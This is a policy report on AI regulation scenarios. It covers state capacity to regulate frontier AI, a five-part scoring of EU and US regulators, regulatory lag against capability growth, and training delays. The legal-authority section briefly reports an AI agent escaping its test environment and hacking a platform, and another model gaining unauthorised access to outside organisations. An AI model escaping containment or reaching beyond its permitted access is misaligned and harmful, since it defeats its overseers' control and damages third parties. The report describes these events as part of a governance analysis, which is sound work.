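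Weak regulation can also have causes other than rivalry. Barnett and Scher suggest that countries might relax their rules to attract AI investment, which could happen among close allies. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a bipartisan House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. Companies have a reason to want this that is unrelated to China, since one set of rules is cheaper to follow than fifty.

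The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argues that the United States and China are not currently in a real race, and that American companies have used the story of one to attract resources and justify lighter regulation. His first claim is hard to accept in late 2026, when Chinese laboratories are less than a year behind and both governments treat AI as a matter of national power. His second may be right even if the race is real. If the second is right, better relations with China would remove one argument against regulation, but companies would still have an interest in arguing against it.

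Whether rivalry weakens regulation often depends on whether politicians believe that rules would make them lose the race. Abiri argues that rules would not, because advantages in AI disappear too quickly to be worth the risk. The gap between American and Chinese models, for example, fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. This argument is less decisive than it looks, because a country can stay ahead for years if it keeps advancing. Abiri also points out that clear rules can speed up investment by reducing uncertainty. A government that accepts this could regulate more while competing just as hard.

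### Regulating at home first

Domestic regulation may also influence relations between states. Ball sees no current path to global governance of advanced AI, because the United States and China are in a long struggle over many issues and international institutions are weakening. Ball therefore argues that the United States should focus mainly on governance at home. Ball expects that brief opportunities for international cooperation may arise later, and that the United States will be best placed to use them if it already has rules that demonstrably work and that other countries can copy.

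Under the proposal, government would license several private bodies to set safety standards and audit AI developers. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers misusing their models. Ball thinks private bodies would make later cooperation easier because they work across borders more readily than governments do. That seems doubtful for an agreement with China, which would probably not let an American-licensed auditor into its data centres. However, the general argument for starting at home does not depend on using private bodies, and a public regulator could serve the same purpose.

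Belfield gives a more detailed sequence. Companies would first have to tell their governments about the largest training runs. Later, they would also have to assess the risks before starting these runs and open their data centres to auditors. An international agency would then harmonise the national systems and check that they worked, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material. Finally, states without a certified system would lose the right to import advanced AI chips. Belfield expects this to take years or decades, and the plan assumes that the best AI will continue to need huge quantities of chips.

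The order makes sense because American officials can't assure China that no training run exceeds an agreed limit if they don't know which runs are under way in Texas. But domestic capacity is a precondition only for agreements this demanding, and governments signed the Bletchley Declaration with little of it. Agreements can also create capacity. Standard safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty require a state to set up its own system of accounting for nuclear material, and Belfield's rule on chip imports would give governments a strong reason to set up AI regulators. Political scientists call such simultaneous bargaining at home and abroad a two-level game.

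A country that followed the domestic-first strategy would build a capable regulator while rivalry was still intense and no agreement existed. This is one of the six combinations that the single axis leaves out, so an official using that axis could not describe the strategy or test it.

### When to split an axis

A reasonable rule for planners is to split an axis only when the ranking of policies differs between the resulting cells, and otherwise to keep it as one.

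Suppose no agreement exists and a government can fund only one of three things: more people to test AI models, talks on shared safety standards, or a hotline to a rival for AI emergencies. If the government can't yet test models, hiring testers probably comes first however intense the rivalry, because its diplomats could offer little and check little. If it already has good testers and relations are friendly, the talks probably come first. If it has good testers but relations are hostile, the hotline probably comes first, since talks on standards would be slow and misreading an accident could be dangerous.

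These rankings are guesses. If they are right, capacity and rivalry each need an axis, but the two cells with a weak government can share a scenario, which leaves three scenarios instead of four.

The answer also depends on who is using the scenarios. An education ministry deciding between age checks for chatbots and training for teachers would probably rank them the same way regardless of relations between the United States and China. It could therefore leave great-power rivalry out of its scenarios, but a defence ministry could not.

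CFG did something close to this when it grouped its combinations into storylines. In its storyline about conflict between the United States and China, it asked whether changing other parameters, such as the availability of downloadable models, would meaningfully affect decisions. If a change would not, CFG merged that variation into another scenario. It admits that this lost some nuance.

The rule has a weakness, because the ranking of policies can stay the same across cells while their benefits differ greatly. Hiring testers might be the best option in two cells but do ten times as much good in one as in the other. Merging the cells would not change which policy someone should choose, but it would mislead anyone setting that policy's budget.

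### Evidence from crisis planning

Some early evidence suggests that broad labels hide differences of this kind. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) examined what a government would need to be able to do in an AI emergency. They considered four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each class, they chose three yes-or-no axes and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. For cyberattacks, the axes were whether somebody intends the harm, whether few or many actors have the technology, and whether AI acts without human approval.

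The team then judged which government capabilities each scenario would require and which had no substitute. Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities the team rated, while biological scenarios required few. Requirements varied about as much within a class of threat as between classes. Mengesha and colleagues take this to suggest that the axes matter more for planning than the names of the threats. A government that prepared for "a cyberattack" could therefore be about as wrong about the capabilities it needed as one that had prepared for a different class of threat.

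This was a pilot in which the team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, none more than twice, and relied on its own judgement instead of a panel of experts. Its axes are also not geopolitical, so the result supports splitting dimensions carefully in general but does not specifically support separating governance from rivalry.

The pilot holds both of those variables fixed. It assumes a generally competent government, and none of its axes covers whether rival states would help in a crisis. International joint action ranks near the top under most of the decision rules that Mengesha and colleagues tried. Its ranking might well fall if half the scenarios included a hostile China that refused to take part, and under the rule above, that drop would be a good reason to add rivalry as an axis.

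### Keeping the set usable

One objection to using so many axes is that nobody will use the resulting set. Eight combinations are already more than most ministers will remember, and adding yes-or-no questions about the aim, speed and persistence of regulation would make 64. CFG aimed for no more than about ten storylines to avoid overwhelming its readers. Larger sets also take more work to assess. Judging all 65 capabilities in the 28 scenarios that Mengesha and colleagues collected would take 1,820 assessments for each complete set of ratings, and they stopped at 13 capabilities for lack of time.

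The objection is a good reason to limit the number of scenarios, but not the number of axes. The Government Office for Science used six axes and CFG used nine questions, yet each published five scenarios. Planners can split the axes in their own analysis and show readers only the combinations where their decisions would change.

Four scenarios would often be enough to cover governance and rivalry. Two are the ends of the single axis. In the third, capable governments race without an agreement, which would show what regulation can achieve before relations improve. In the fourth, governments sign an agreement they can't enforce, which would expose any plan that relies on promises alone. If a meeting has time for only two scenarios, the single axis may still be the best choice, as long as someone explains that governments can regulate before the race ends.

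## How to measure a state's capacity to regulate AI

Two scenario writers who call a government "capable" will mean different things unless they score capacity in the same way. For decades, the World Bank and political scientists have scored how well states work. Their measures are a natural place to start, though nobody designed them for AI.

### General measures of state capacity

*The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes how the World Bank combines 35 sources, all either surveys of households and firms or expert assessments, into six scores for each of more than 200 economies. Two of the scores concern capacity directly. Government effectiveness covers public services, the civil service and policymaking, and regulatory quality covers the ability to make and carry out rules that promote the private sector. The other four cover political voice, stability,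 the rule of law and corruption. The Bank publishes no overall score, partly because many sources feed into several scores, which makes the scores more correlated than they otherwise would be.

All six scores measure perceptions. Perceptions are useful where law and practice differ, since a factory owner knows whether inspectors actually come. But hardly any households or firms have dealt with a regulator of advanced AI, so survey respondents have little experience to draw on.

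Hanson and Sigman, in *Leviathan’s Latent Dimensions* (2021), measure something narrower, a state's ability to defend itself, keep order, run basic infrastructure and collect taxes. They use 21 indicators, such as how often a country holds a census and how much of its tax revenue comes from income tax, which is harder to collect than tariffs. They treat capacity as a hidden quantity that shows up imperfectly in each indicator:

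x = c + λy + ε

Here x is a country's value on one indicator in one year, y is its hidden capacity, λ is how strongly the indicator reflects capacity, c is a constant and ε is error. Given enough indicators, a statistical procedure can estimate y. Hanson and Sigman distinguished three kinds of capacity, for taxing, coercing and administering, but expected them to support one another. They tried models with one, two and three hidden capacities to test whether they could separate the kinds in the data, and only the one-capacity model gave consistently stable results. Their capacity score has a correlation of 0.91 with the World Bank's score for government effectiveness.

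The best argument for using a general score is that states that collect taxes well also tend to run good ministries, so they may regulate AI well too. However, this pattern comes from comparing countries as different as Somalia and Singapore. Most governments that matter in AI scenarios are near the top of the scale, where small differences in a general score are not very informative. The data are also old. QoG's *Hanson & Sigman State Capacity Index* ends in 2015 and was last updated in 2020.

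Climate researchers have also projected governance into the future, using the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, five narratives about how the world might develop this century. IIASA, an Austrian research institute, calls governance the main source of doubt about whether countries can carry out climate policies, and says scenario studies have usually left it out. Andrijevic, Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues, in *Governance in socio-economic pathways and its role for future adaptive capacity* (2020), used data on 173 countries from 1995 to 2015 to relate the World Bank's governance scores to income per person, the share of people with higher education and the gap in schooling between men and women. The pathways already had projections for all three, so the team could calculate a governance score for each country in each pathway. In the "rocky road" pathway, where countries turn inward and compete,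 30% of the world's people still live under weak governance in 2050, compared with hardly anybody in the "green road" pathway.

This method is attractive because it derives the governance score from other parts of the scenario, not from the writer's impressions. But it would be of little use for AI, because the score would barely vary in most of the countries where it should vary in a scenario about AI regulation. Germany and Japan score about the same in every pathway because they are already rich and well educated, and the same would probably be true of the United States and Britain. Andrijevic and colleagues also report a single overall score, which the World Bank avoids.

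### Why a high general score may not carry over

The World Bank's definition of regulatory quality includes promoting the private sector, which makes it a poor fit for AI safety. A government that delayed a profitable model because it was dangerous could easily lose points, while one that left AI companies alone might gain some.

Even well-run states can be slow to build a new kind of regulator. The EU's AI Act required every member state to set up a contact point for market surveillance by August 2025. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had told the European Commission that they had done so, according to a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Most of the other 19 score well on general measures of governance, but being able to run a tax office doesn't give a state people who can test an AI model or the legal right to see one.

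Two AI readiness indices are reasonable guides to which countries will benefit from AI, but they mostly measure adoption, and a country can adopt AI quickly without having any control over the companies that make it. The consultancy Oxford Insights ranked 188 governments in 2024 on how ready they were to use AI in public services, and put the United States first. Much of the score came from each country's technology sector, data and infrastructure, so a country with large AI companies did well whether or not its officials could make those companies do anything. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index has a component for regulation and ethics, but this draws on the World Bank's score for government effectiveness and so has the same problems as that score.

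### A measure in five parts

A better measure for scenarios would score what a regulator needs when a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable models) is about to do something dangerous. The scale below scores each of five parts from 0 to 4, with 1 and 3 for cases in between. It doesn't measure what the government uses its capacity for, which needs a separate axis.

| Part | 0 | 2 | 4 |
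|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | no law reaches frontier developers | general laws reach some of their conduct | a law sets safety duties for their most powerful models, released or not |
| Access to information | only what developers publish | voluntary access, or documents demanded case by case | routine inspection, including of unreleased models |
| Staff and budget | nobody who can test a frontier model | a few dozen people who can | enough to examine every leading developer all the time |
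| Power to stop or fine | none | bans or fines on narrow grounds | can halt a dangerous model anywhere and impose fines that hurt |
| Record of use | never used on a frontier developer | has fined one, or made one change a model | has done so repeatedly, and the companies complied |

### Legal authority

The European Union has the most direct law, the AI Act. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the most advanced ones to also address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The European Commission's AI Office could enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

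The law's reach is less clear. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A model made by Anthropic, another American developer, gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to such incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

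The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, has firm authority over chatbots offered to the public. But China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public, so the rules might not cover a dangerous model used only inside a laboratory.

American federal agencies have had to rely largely on older laws. In July 2026, members of Congress were still proposing to require developers to build in a kill switch (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Without waiting for new legislation, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI for possible violations and seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*,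 October 2026). The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It could therefore pursue a company that advertised safeguards it didn't have, but it would find it much harder to act against a company that was honest about a dangerous model.

The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 to test models and do research, and it has no regulatory powers.

### Access to information

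The AI Office can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model and ask for access to it, including its source code (Christoph, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, 2026). The Commission adopted the detailed procedure for such evaluations on 20 July, according to Sorainen's *European legal update* (2026).

So far, the AI Office has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). It asked how some leading developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also reported. By November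 it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk 2026).

The answers may be hard to check. Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders from three non-profit groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The groups point out that the most demanding duties in the Act depend on developers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

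AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, need developers' consent to test unreleased models. Developers have allowed this for some models since 2024 but could stop. An FTC subpoena is compulsory, and in October the agency went on to demand testimony from Anthropic executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. But a subpoena has to serve a consumer protection investigation and can't replace regular inspection.

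The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) receives a lot of information about a chatbot before it launches. Chinese standards require a company to test its model on at least 2,000 questions, many of them about forbidden content. The CAC may therefore know very well what a chatbot will refuse to discuss but have little idea whether it can hack into a bank.

### Private evaluators inside the companies

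Two American developers have let private evaluators see more than most governments see. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from the evaluation group METR had access similar to that of employees. It likened them to the examiners bank supervisors station inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR and three other groups. Each group works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

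There is already some evidence that access to nonpublic information makes a difference. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report in October, and examples missing from the public version led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator who had read only the public version would have been too optimistic about that monitoring.

The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power, though. A bank can't turn its examiners away, and the agency that employs them can order the bank to change how it operates, whereas METR can only write a report. If such evaluators share their findings with the government, a scorer could reasonably add a point for the country's access to information, but shouldn't add any for authority or power. That would change under a scheme like Ball's, in which the government licenses private auditors and can revoke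 their licences.

### Staff and budget

A Commission official told Soares that in July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* puts the number working on safety at over 40, most with technical backgrounds. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for 2027. Christoph cites a report by the non-profit Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

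The EU AI Office has also taken time to find staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had attracted good researchers but still lacked a head of its safety unit and a lead scientific adviser. By August 2026 the office had appointed an adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, and could call on a panel of 60 independent experts.

AISI started with £100 million in 2023 and had more than 100 technical staff by 2025, over twice as many as the AI Office's safety team. Congress gave CAISI's predecessor up to $10 million for 2024. Comparable figures for the CAC are hard to find, and provincial offices do much of its work, so an outsider scoring China would have to judge this part of its capacity from results.

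### Power to stop or fine, and its use

The AI Office has strong formal powers. It can require a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. Refusing to hand over information can bring a fine of up to 1% of turnover. But a model withdrawn from Europe could still run in California, and the developer could go on training its successor.

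Using these powers may also provoke American retaliation. When the European Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law in 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The first fine under the AI Act would very likely fall on an American company too, and it may not come soon. The Commission opened a case against the social network X under its law on online platforms in December 2023 and took two years to issue a fine.

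The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence under its general power over unfair and deceptive practices. It must first obtain an order, and can then seek penalties if the company breaks it. These orders can be severe. In 2021 the FTC made the photo app Everalbum delete the facial recognition models it had built from its users' pictures. But Everalbum was tiny, and the FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic has so far produced only demands for documents and testimony.

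The CAC has the strongest record of the four, although mostly outside frontier AI. It ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi in 2021 and fined it about $1.2 billion a year later for breaking data laws. In 2025 it acted against more than 3,500 AI apps and other products in the first stage of a single campaign. Chinese AI companies have good reason to expect the CAC to use its powers, but it is less certain that the agency would use them against a national champion over a risk unrelated to content.

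### Scoring the European Union and the United States

The scores below count only EU institutions and the US federal government, and leave out national regulators and American states.

The EU gets 3 for legal authority because it has a dedicated law whose scope is partly disputed. It gets 3 for information because it can demand documents and model access but depends heavily on what developers declare. It gets 2 for staff because its safety team has about 40 people. It gets 3 for power because the AI Office can impose large fines and remove a model from Europe but can't halt it elsewhere. It gets 1 for its record because it has sent formal requests but has not yet fined a developer or made one change a model.

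The United States scores 2 for authority because consumer law covers some of what developers do. It scores 2 for information because it can use voluntary testing and subpoenas. It also scores 2 for staff, but this is the least certain of the ten scores because it is based more on the quality of CAISI's published tests than on any headcount. It scores 1 for power because the FTC usually needs an earlier order before it can impose a fine, and 1 for its record for the same reason as in Europe.

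| Part | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | 3 | 2 |
| Access to information | 3 | 2 |
| Staff and budget | 2 | 2 |
| Power to stop or fine | 3 | 1 |
| Record of use | 1 | 1 |
| **Average** | **2.4** | **1.6** |
| **Weakest part** | **1** | **1** |

Averaging the parts puts the EU well ahead. If the weakest part caps the total, the two score the same, because neither has yet made a frontier developer do more than answer questions.

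The choice between the average and the cap also affects which reforms look worthwhile. Suppose the EU hires enough testers to raise its staff score to 3. Its average rises to 2.6, but its cap stays at 1. If it instead orders one developer to change a model, its record score rises to 2. Its average again rises to 2.6, and its cap rises to 2.

A scorer could object that the American figures ignore emergency powers. President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make developers report their largest training runs, and a president who thought a model threatened national security could probably do much more. Raising the scores for authority and power to 3 each would lift the American average to 2.2, close to Europe's, but the cap would still be 1.

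Letting the record set the cap may be unfair to new regulators, which all start without one. The record is arguably evidence about the other four parts rather than a separate part. Without it, the cap is 2 for the EU, because of staff, and 1 for the United States, because of power. Leaving the record out of the cap is probably better for scenarios set in 2030, when today's short record will be of little use. Readers can still use the record to judge how far to trust the other scores.

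Whether to cap or average the scores depends on what the government in the scenario has to do. An average suits tasks where a strong part can make up for a weak one. For example, a government that only wants early warning of a dangerous model needs information and people who understand it, and AISI manages that through voluntary cooperation. Stopping the model requires every part, so strength in one can't make up for the lack of another. AISI could hire another hundred testers and still score 0 for both legal authority and power. Even if it told ministers exactly how dangerous a model was, they would have to find some other way to keep it off the market.

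## How far rules lag behind AI capability

The capacity scale measures what a regulator can do once it acts, but not how soon it acts. The EU proposed its AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce the duties on the most powerful models until August 2026. Law and institutions tend to change more slowly than the technology they govern, which legal scholars call the pacing problem.

### Why rules come late

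David Collingridge described the underlying difficulty, which he called the dilemma of control, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a government can easily change its course but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Downloadable AI models are an extreme case, because a developer can easily hold one back before release but nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

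In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), which he edited with two others, the law professor Gary Marchant gave two causes for the lag. Laws tend to assume that a technology will stay roughly as it was when they were drafted, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower. These causes need different remedies, because a law that is easy to update helps with the first but does little to speed up an agency with a two-year backlog.

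### Five stages of delay

A government first has to notice that something new may need rules. It then decides what the rules should require, passes them into law, sets standards for how companies can comply with them, and starts to enforce them. The AI Act went through these stages at different speeds for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants.

| Stage | General-purpose models | High-risk uses (stand-alone systems) |
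|---|---|---|
| Noticing | June 2020 to December 2022 (30 months) | before the April 2021 proposal |
| Deciding | to December 2023 (12 months) | April 2021 to December 2023 (32 months) |
| Legislating | to August 2024 (8 months) | to August 2024 (8 months) |
| Setting standards | to August 2025 (12 months) | to December 2027 (40 months) |
| Enforcing | powers began August 2026 (12 months) | not before December 2027 |

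The middle column starts with OpenAI's GPT-3, which could already write essays and simple code. The European Commission's proposal came ten months later and set no duties for such models. The Council, which represents national governments, added some to its position in December 2022, six days after ChatGPT came out. The starting date is debatable, and counting from ChatGPT's release gives a total of 44 months instead of 74.

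Late standards caused the longest delay for high-risk uses. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the standards were not ready. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The resulting law was the first set of amendments to the Act and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm. The high-risk rules would have applied six days later. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products, according to the trade association Leaseurope.

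Other parts of the Act do apply. Its bans on practices such as social scoring took effect in February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models followed that August. Since 2 December 2026, AI-generated content has had to carry a machine-readable label, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that the amending law also banned "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude pictures of people. So the EU can change its rules within about eight months when a deadline is close.

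### How far capability moves in the meantime

If capability doubles every T months, then during a lag of L months it grows by a factor of

2^(L/T)

In the METR figures that the Government Office for Science quotes, task length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or about 7.5 doublings, in 23 months, so task length doubled about every three months. Even if the true figure for February 2026 were only six hours, the doubling time would be about three and a half months.

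Two other estimates are slower. METR's first paper on the subject, in March 2025, found a doubling time of about seven months for models since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months. The table applies all three estimates to lags in the EU's timetable.

| Lag | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
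|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months, to pass the postponement | 6 | 4 | 2.2 |
| 12 months, from duties on general-purpose models to enforcement | 16 | 8 | 3.3 |
| 16 months, the postponement for stand-alone systems | 40 | 16 | 4.9 |
| 40 months, from proposal to law in force | 10,000 | 1,000 | 52 |

The last row shows how sensitive the formula is over long periods. Most of those 40 months fell before the recent acceleration, so 52 is by far the most realistic of the three figures. A planner can use the formula with some confidence for a one-year lag, but with hardly any for a five-year lag.

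The doubling time may also be shrinking. In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), its main finding is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. That finding doesn't rest on task length alone, but if the doubling time for task length fell from four months to two halfway through a 12-month lag, the growth factor would be 2^(6/4 + 6/2), or about 23, instead of 8. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so legislators would have to take METR's estimate largely on trust, and secrecy of this kind lengthens the noticing stage.

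### What task length leaves out

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines task length by how long a human expert takes, not by how long the AI works. The tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. Models do worse on messier work, and their results drop substantially when people judge the whole product instead of running automatic tests. The human experts also start each task with little context, like new contractors, so an experienced employee might finish a two-hour task faster.

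By May 2026, METR was also warning that the measure was unreliable above 16 hours because its collection had too few long tasks. It added longer and more open-ended tasks in November, in an update whose title describes capabilities as getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America, some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful.

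A model that can do tasks 16 times as long is not 16 times as dangerous. Many rules also hardly depend on capability. For example, a duty to label AI-generated pictures makes as much sense for a weak image generator as for a strong one. Lag matters most for rules about abilities that models gain suddenly, such as breaking into a well-defended network.

### When the more capable state does worse

Suppose two states each want to stop the release of the first AI model that would let an amateur shut down a power grid. The more capable state would have a 90% chance of success, but its rules take effect in month 24. The weaker state would have only a 50% chance, but its rules take effect in month 6. Suppose also that the danger arrives when task length reaches 50 times today's level, which takes about 5.6 doublings (log₂ 50).

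| Doubling time | Dangerous model arrives | Capable state's chance of stopping it | Weaker state's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | month 17 | 0% | 50% |
| 7 months | month 40 | 90% | 50% |

These numbers are invented, but the weaker state does better whenever its rules start before the dangerous model arrives, the capable state's rules start afterward, and the harm is hard to undo. If the problem were a chatbot that gave bad medical advice, the capable state could order a fix in month 24 and might soon make up for the delay.

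Britain and the EU are a partial real-world example. In 2023, Britain set up a government team to test AI models but gave it no powers. The EU gained strong powers in August 2026. Between those dates, Britain was probably more likely than the EU to get early warning of a dangerous model, but neither had an AI law it could use to make a developer withdraw one.

Months are a poor unit for a lag axis because a 24-month lag is harmless if the dangerous ability is four years away but disastrous if it is one year away. A planner could instead ask whether the rules take effect before models gain that ability. Two scenarios might describe the same strong regulator in 2030 and differ only in whether its rules came in time, which a description of 2030 alone would not show.

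### The case for waiting

Early rules can also lock in mistakes. CFG's *The closing window for AI governance* warns that the AI Act may be premature, will be difficult to amend, and could commit institutions to a path that doesn't match how AI develops. The Act's history partly supports this. If the EU had passed the 2021 proposal within a year, the law would have had no duties for general-purpose models when ChatGPT came out a few months later. The long negotiation gave lawmakers time to add them.

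They could also have added them later, since the 2026 changes show that the law can be amended. But postponing a date is easier than rebuilding a law around different categories once companies have spent money complying with the old ones.

How much harm a mistaken rule does depends on the kind of rule. Requiring developers to report large training runs and serious incidents commits a government to very little, and the reports help officials notice sooner when new rules are needed. A detailed rule about how developers must build their models could be out of date within a year. Governments should probably pass reporting requirements early and wait longer before prescribing designs.

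### Rules that are easier to update

Lawmakers can shorten the lag by writing a trigger into the law, so that new models come under it without a new vote. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Officials can check this fairly easily, but the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls over time. CFG cites an Epoch AI estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model at the threshold two years later with about a ninth of the computing power, well below the trigger.

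A trigger based on capability avoids that drift, but people can disagree about whether a model has reached it. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI making progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. In November 2026 the company wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had probably crossed it already. A regulator enforcing such a threshold would have the same dispute with the company's lawyers.

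Legislatures can also delegate changes to rules, as the EU did by letting the Commission change the 10²⁵ threshold unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Delegation makes changes faster, but it doesn't help officials notice that the threshold is wrong. It also covers only the powers the legislature delegated, so the Commission could not postpone the high-risk rules on its own. American agencies have had less freedom to stretch old laws since 2024, when the Supreme Court stopped courts from deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

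A sunset clause makes a law expire unless the legislature renews it, which addresses the worry about lock-in. But useful rules can also lapse because of an unrelated quarrel. An American law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks expired in September 2025, and Congress did not restore it until November.

### Slowing the technology

Those remedies all reduce L, but a government or company could instead try to increase T. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the company wanted to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and no security incident had prompted the decision. As an experiment, Anthropic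 will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a much smaller effect. In a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's research continues while one training run waits. Six weeks of security work might still prevent a theft even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date, a benefit this estimate doesn't measure.

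Waiting periods cause longer delays in the same model. If developers kept to a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

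Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence and found that researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate and wants developers to stop altogether. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects stopping as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

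A delay of 126 days is about half the time the EU needed just to postpone a deadline, and about a tenth of the time it took to bring its proposed law into force. That delay could be very useful to a regulator that has its rules ready and needs time to test a model, but it would be too short for a legislature to write those rules.

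## Policy reversals and partisan change

A government can introduce rules on time and repeal them before they matter. Suppose two scenarios each describe a United States with strict AI rules in 2030. In one, the rules date from 2026 and both parties accept them. In the other, Congress passed them in 2029 and the opposition has promised to repeal them. If scenarios are scored only on their level of governance in 2030, these two would get the same score, but a Chinese official deciding whether to trust an American promise would treat them very differently. Planners should therefore describe how governance changes over time. American policy since 2023 shows how often it can change direction.

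### Orders on AI models

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed testing and reporting duties on AI developers. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, which the law firm Linklaters reads as a sign that he wanted lighter regulation. He could revoke it without Congress because it was an executive order that Congress had never voted on.

CAISI's voluntary testing of models before release, which began under Biden as part of the policy, continued under Trump, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out. A repeal can therefore make regulation less stringent while leaving much of a government's capacity in place.

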